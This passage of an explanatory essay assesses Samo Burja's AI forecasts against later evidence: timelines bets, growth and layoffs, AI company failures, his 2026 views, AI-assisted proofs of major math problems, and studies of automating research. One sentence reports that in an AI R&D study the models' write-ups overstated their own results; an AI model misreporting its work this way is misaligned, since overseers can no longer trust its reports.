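Burja made his best-known forecast about AI while explaining why he opposed a race with China. Labenz had asked him about a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, to slow China down while the United States built superintelligence first. Burja said the plan might make sense if superintelligence were five years away, but not if it were 20 or 200 years away. He didn't think it was five years away, and said he was "happy to bet with anyone" on it. He used the two longer figures to make a point about policy and gave no date of his own.

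Aschenbrenner had set out his case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He judged that models had progressed from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2, 2019) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4, 2023). He then asked what had driven this progress and whether it would continue.

His main measure is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. He estimated that each had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He expected it to grow by a further factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. His best guess was 100,000, about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected additional gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a chatbot use tools and think at length before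 it answers.

He argued that a second jump of that size could produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A company could then run millions of copies day and night and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Superintelligence would follow before the end of the decade. The argument is strong because it only requires AI to become good at AI research, which takes place largely on computers and gives measurable results.

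Burja's own view of science also supports the argument against him. If a shortage of excellent scientists is holding AI back, millions of automated ones would end the shortage. Burja's best reply is that copies of a competent engineer are no substitute for one scientist who overturns the field, and that more engineering could still run into the kind of scientific barrier he had warned about.

Evidence from 2026 supports the first half of Aschenbrenner's argument better than the second. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a few months after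 Aschenbrenner's date. But nearly doubling the pace is far short of making ten years of progress in one, and the models' poor results on designing evaluations suggest that choosing research directions will be hard to automate.

Helm-Burger took up the bet in *A bet for Samo Burja*, a LessWrong post, offering $1,000 against Burja's $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. At those odds, Burja would expect to profit unless he thought the chance of AGI was above 91%. Helm-Burger agreed with him that AGI would take fundamental advances beyond the transformer and that enthusiasm for chatbots was distracting scientists. But he expected language models to become good enough to help those scientists make the advances quickly, by testing many ideas in parallel.

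The thread has no reply from Burja, so the two never agreed on terms. Helm-Burger suggested using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose requirements for AGI include assembling a model car. A system could far exceed people at almost all intellectual work and still fail that requirement. Helm-Burger also wrongly remembered Burja as predicting AGI in 20 to 50 years.

If the five years run from the interview's release, they end in September 2029, so as of December 2026 nobody has won. Current forecasts fall on both sides of that date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which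 campaigns against building superintelligence, is less definite. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI says it wouldn't be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, but would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than twenty years away.

A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites two surveys with much later forecasts. In one, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of automating all human jobs by 2116. In the other, the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. Both surveys predate Burja's interview and most of the progress described above. The experts' answer also depended heavily on the wording. In the same survey, their date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047.

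Burja's position was less daring in 2024 than it may sound now. Three weeks after his interview came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Even 2,000 days from then would end in March 2030, after the period covered by Burja's bet. Winning would therefore be weak evidence of his foresight, but losing would count heavily against him because he had offered the bet to anyone.

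### Growth, jobs and company failures

Burja said that the United States had no plan for solvency except an AI revolution, and that only such a revolution could give the Western world growth of 4 or 5% a year. If AI delivered everything its promoters promised, he thought growth might reach 10 or 20%. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in just over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%. If AI worked only as well as it did in 2024, he saw no chance of 5 or 6% growth, or of automating work fast enough to make up for a worldwide labour shortage.

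The US economy grew by 2.8% in 2024 and by about 2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Burja's forecast has held up so far, even though AI has become much more capable than his condition required. Some of the growth came from building AI rather than using it, and spending on data centres doesn't show that AI is replacing labour. The economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. His figure overstates how much this investment added to growth, because the US imported much of the equipment.

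Employment figures don't show rapid automation either. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%, though hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. A count of layoffs misses cases where companies replace workers by not hiring. Goldman estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend.

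These results are weak evidence of what more capable agents will do. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and many of the agents described above are only months old. Burja was right about growth through 2025, but because of his condition, he wouldn't have been wrong if better AI had raised growth.

His forecast that most AI companies would soon fold has held up less well. He expected this because they were losing a lot of money very quickly, though he exempted the giants and "whoever's working with" Amazon or Microsoft. Some did fail. Humane, which made a wearable AI device, sold its assets to HP in February 2025 and switched its product off, and Builder.ai, a British company that sold AI-assisted app development, became insolvent a few months later. Larger companies have absorbed others. Before the interview, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had hired away the leaders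 of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, and Labenz remarked that Burja's view of the smaller companies was becoming the consensus. In 2026 Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX, which also bought the coding tool Cursor.

The forecast is hard to score because Burja didn't say which companies he was counting, or whether a sale counts as folding. Mistral, a smaller French developer, was still releasing large models in October 2026. Anthropic's success fits the forecast, because Amazon and Google had both invested billions in the company before Burja spoke, which by his own wording put it among those he expected to survive. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic raised about $81 billion and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

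## His 2026 view of AI and the stagnation of science

By 2026 Burja believed that a real AI revolution had begun. He said so in *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, the first episode of the podcast Buying Into the Singularity. The host, Nevin Freeman, said they were recording the day before SpaceX first sold shares to the public. *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* (Ruwitch, 2026) dates the start of trading to 12 June 2026, so they spoke on 11 June. Freeman heads Reserve, a cryptocurrency company that was about to launch investment products tracking the AI supply chain, and they spent much of the interview discussing what to buy.

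### The 30% estimate

Burja gave "this current human civilization" about a 30% chance of reaching the singularity. In the other 70%, he imagined people 2,000 or 5,000 years from now marvelling that North Americans burned rocks for fuel and yet built data centres. These people would say that if only the North Americans had built five times more, a superintelligence would have answered all their questions.

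Part of the 70% is the decay that his theory of stagnation predicts, in which institutions fail until engineering knowledge disappears with them. He also included catastrophic misuse of early AI, such as an army using it to destroy something modern society can't run without, forcing survivors to start again. He even counted futures in which machines replace humanity.

Burja's 70% is therefore not a prediction that language models will stop improving. In the future he joked about, the technology would work, but people give up just before achieving it. He acknowledged only in passing that the singularity might be impossible. The 30% is also not his estimate of the chance of superintelligence, since a machine civilisation that replaced us would presumably have it. These odds are compatible with his 2024 bet against superintelligence within five years, because it could be fairly likely eventually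 but still unlikely by 2029.

Burja gave no date, but his estimate limits which dates make sense. Suppose each year has a fixed chance *a* of reaching the singularity and a fixed chance *c* that civilisation fails first. The chance of ever reaching the singularity is then a/(a + c), which is 30% when c is about 2.3 times a. Someone who expected the singularity to take 20 years on average would have to expect collapse in about nine. If civilisation were expected to last another century, the expected wait for the singularity would be more than 200 years.

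Burja didn't say how much of the 70% was decay and how much was misuse of AI. A short timeline is easier to reconcile with the 30% if the 70% is mostly misuse, because that danger grows with the technology. The split also matters in practice, since decay is a reason to build AI sooner and misuse is a reason to be careful.

### A revolution that is easy to abandon

Burja argues that in most futures where our civilisation does well, "we get something like a real AI revolution". He says today's investments and scientific work prove worthwhile in those futures, and people forget them in the others. Freeman asked whether it therefore makes sense to act for the good futures even if they are less likely than not, and Burja agreed.

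This is sound advice for someone choosing shares if collapse would wipe out every investment equally. It is worse advice if decline is slow, because people retiring in 2060 would still want savings even if civilisation failed in 2300. The argument also doesn't justify building AI quickly. Buying a few shares barely affects the odds, but building AI does affect them, and haste could make some of the disasters in the 70% more likely.

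Burja thought it was "still so easy for us to step away from" AI, as he believed the West had done with nuclear power. He said opponents could use water rights to stop a data centre, although by his account Californian almonds need far more water than all the state's data centres. He also thought AI companies were perhaps a year or two from a serious financial mistake, because they were making deals in which one firm is another's customer, lender and investor at once. But the whole world rarely abandons a technology. China kept building nuclear plants, as Burja pointed out, and several companies in China and the United States are now competing to build better AI.

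When Freeman asked what he had invested in, Burja called the AI companies good ideas, along with ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print advanced chips. He also recommended Carl Zeiss, the German firm that polishes ASML's mirrors, though a foundation owns it and its mirror division is not publicly listed. Burja gave no amounts, but said his portfolio pretty much follows the Bismarck Brief's favourable company verdicts. He therefore stands to gain if investors come to share his view. He also expected SpaceX's share sale to go well, and CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) confirms that it did.

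### What changed after 2024

The biggest change is in how Burja talks about compute. In 2024 he complained that adding more of it wasn't achieving much. In 2026 he said that AI looked likely to need at least a hundredfold increase. He could imagine present-day industry managing the first tenfold increase, but thought the second would take something like fusion power, data centres in orbit or robots that do basic construction work. He made a similar case in Jaffee and Burja (2026), *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI*, an interview released the day after he spoke to Freeman, where he described AI as a surge in demand that spreads through energy, manufacturing and construction.

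He had also become warier of the new designs he had looked forward to in 2024. He now called scaling the most "pro-human" hypothesis, because an AI that depends on chip plants, turbine factories and governments gives all of them some power over it. He thought a small group could build superintelligence by itself if a new design made AI 10 to 50 times better on ordinary hardware, and he doubted most people could stay sane in that position.

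He still hadn't decided whether scaling or a new design would bring about the AI revolution. He described Anthropic's hope that AI will discover better architectures and SpaceX's plan for data centres in space as different bets on it. He still thought there were several kinds of intelligence, and said a self-driving car was no less intelligent than a chatbot. He called AI programming "quite real" but didn't mention using AI in his own research.

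### Two famous problems

The best evidence that AI can end scientific stagnation came after the interview. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

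It isn't clear how much of the idea was theirs. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, with a lot of help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the speed can become infinite even without an outside force. Terence Tao describes the result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

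On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... to complex values of s. Under the hypothesis, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2, apart from some well-understood cases. If so, the number of primes below x never differs from a known estimate by much more than the square root of x.

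The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

A purely institutional theory of stagnation does not easily explain these proofs. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and they needed no factory or licence to solve it. The simpler explanation is that the problem was extremely hard and AI helped to solve it, though Burja could say that careers reward safer problems.

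Mathematicians disagree about whether such proofs count as progress. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that language models can solve major open problems but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese report, explains their reasoning. A solution used to mean that someone had found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. Solving problems is only a proxy for mathematical understanding, and a company can maximise the proxy without producing much understanding.

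This is another example of Goodhart's law. The medallists' other worry resembles Burja's succession problem. Students become mathematicians partly by working on problems, and ideas survive because people teach them to each other. If AI solves the problems and nobody absorbs the ideas, the number of correct proofs could grow while fewer people understand them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He points out that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are already too much for any one mathematician to fully absorb, and that a group of mathematicians can interpret an AI proof in the same way. The Riemann proof partly supports him, since a shorter version, of 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the original.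 A shorter proof is a start, though it isn't the same as an idea that students can use.

### Inventing a method

Much of science lacks the precise statement and perfect test of success that came with the Riemann hypothesis. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models spent thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

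The test used only one technique, so another might have suited the models better. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human result. They already had information about the technique, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They assigned the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and a second model and set of tools failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have favoured approaches like their own, though they knew the questions far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

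Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method when it had models without internet access compete to improve a measurable result. The best entries combined ingredients similar to existing ones. Agents do better on more ordinary research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored an average of 65% on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects. In an earlier trial, AI failed every task that one staff member gave it.

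Anthropic's description of its own work falls in between. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. This would make AI an excellent engineer in Burja's sense, but he would say the paradigm shifts are what matter.

Feedback may explain much of the difference from mathematics, since a machine-learning experiment costs money and, unlike a proof checker, gives a noisy result. If so, AI could become good at inventing methods once experiments get cheaper or models get better at choosing them.

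### More papers, less science

AI might even slow science down. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) start from the fact that scientists published 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, while progress, by the measures they collected, stayed constant or slowed. For example, 90% of the discoveries behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes were from the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015, although part of the fall may be because committees take longer to recognise a discovery.

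Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the large number of papers being published is part of the problem. Scientists can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already famous, and an original paper is likely to go unnoticed. Universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. AI makes papers easier to write, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. AI also makes mistakes easier to make, and they had already found that errors in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

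A study of 41 million papers, cited in Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, provides some evidence of this narrowing. It found that scientists who use AI publish more and earn more citations, but that their work as a group covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* cautions that the career benefits in the study are correlations, since ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI.

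Djajadikerta also explains how good predictions can hide a bad theory. In the 19th century, William Farr found that cholera killed more Londoners on low ground, and he blamed foul air collecting there. The low districts were in fact closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak very well, but it would not have discovered a waterborne germ, because nobody had recorded anything about germs.

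A reader commenting under *How AI could slow scientific progress* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders they criticise were predicting what very different future systems would do. The objection has since become stronger. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a forgettable paper. But the incentives that produce forgettable papers remain, and better AI will make those easier to write too.

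### What thinking can't speed up

Even a brilliant AI scientist can speed up only the thinking part of a project. If thinking takes a share *s* of the time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times faster. The shares below are illustrative.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |
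| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 10% | 1.1 times faster | 1.1 times faster |

A mathematical proof belongs near the top of the table. A new drug is further down, because researchers have to wait to see how it affects patients in a trial. A nuclear power station is near the bottom, because its builders need materials tests, a licence, a site and years of construction.

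The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculates that automating all intellectual work, about a third of the US economy, would raise output by only 50%. In a related model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output is 4% above its normal path after 20 years of automation and 19% above after 40. The paper also mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold shows that the shares in the table can change, because a good enough prediction can replace a laboratory experiment.

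AI has no comparable way to get around the need for permission. If Burja is right that institutions prevented a nuclear-powered civilisation, better physics won't bring one about. Even if an AI wrote a flawless licence application, the regulator could still take years to answer it.

His 2026 argument partly avoids this difficulty because it relies less on AI's discoveries than on its demand for industrial goods. Data centres need chips, finely polished mirrors, gas turbines, steel and cement. As factories make more of these, unit costs fall and other industries can afford them too. Burja thinks this could be enough to restart "the engine of industrial society". He believed that growth in Taiwan had already reached 10% that quarter, and suggested that the Netherlands might be next.

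The Dutch forecast looks very optimistic. ASML's sales in 2024 were equal to about 2.5% of the country's GDP. Even if its suppliers and related firms were together three times as large as ASML, and all the group's sales counted towards GDP, those sales would have to double in one year to add ten percentage points to growth.

Burja also expects an old technology, natural gas, to meet most of the early demand for energy. He thinks data centres will burn much more of it, so he was optimistic about TotalEnergies, a French oil and gas company. He thinks small modular reactors will probably work within about ten years, partly because data centres will want their own power supply. But he suspects China may be the place to build them, because its engineers have so much practice building nuclear plants.
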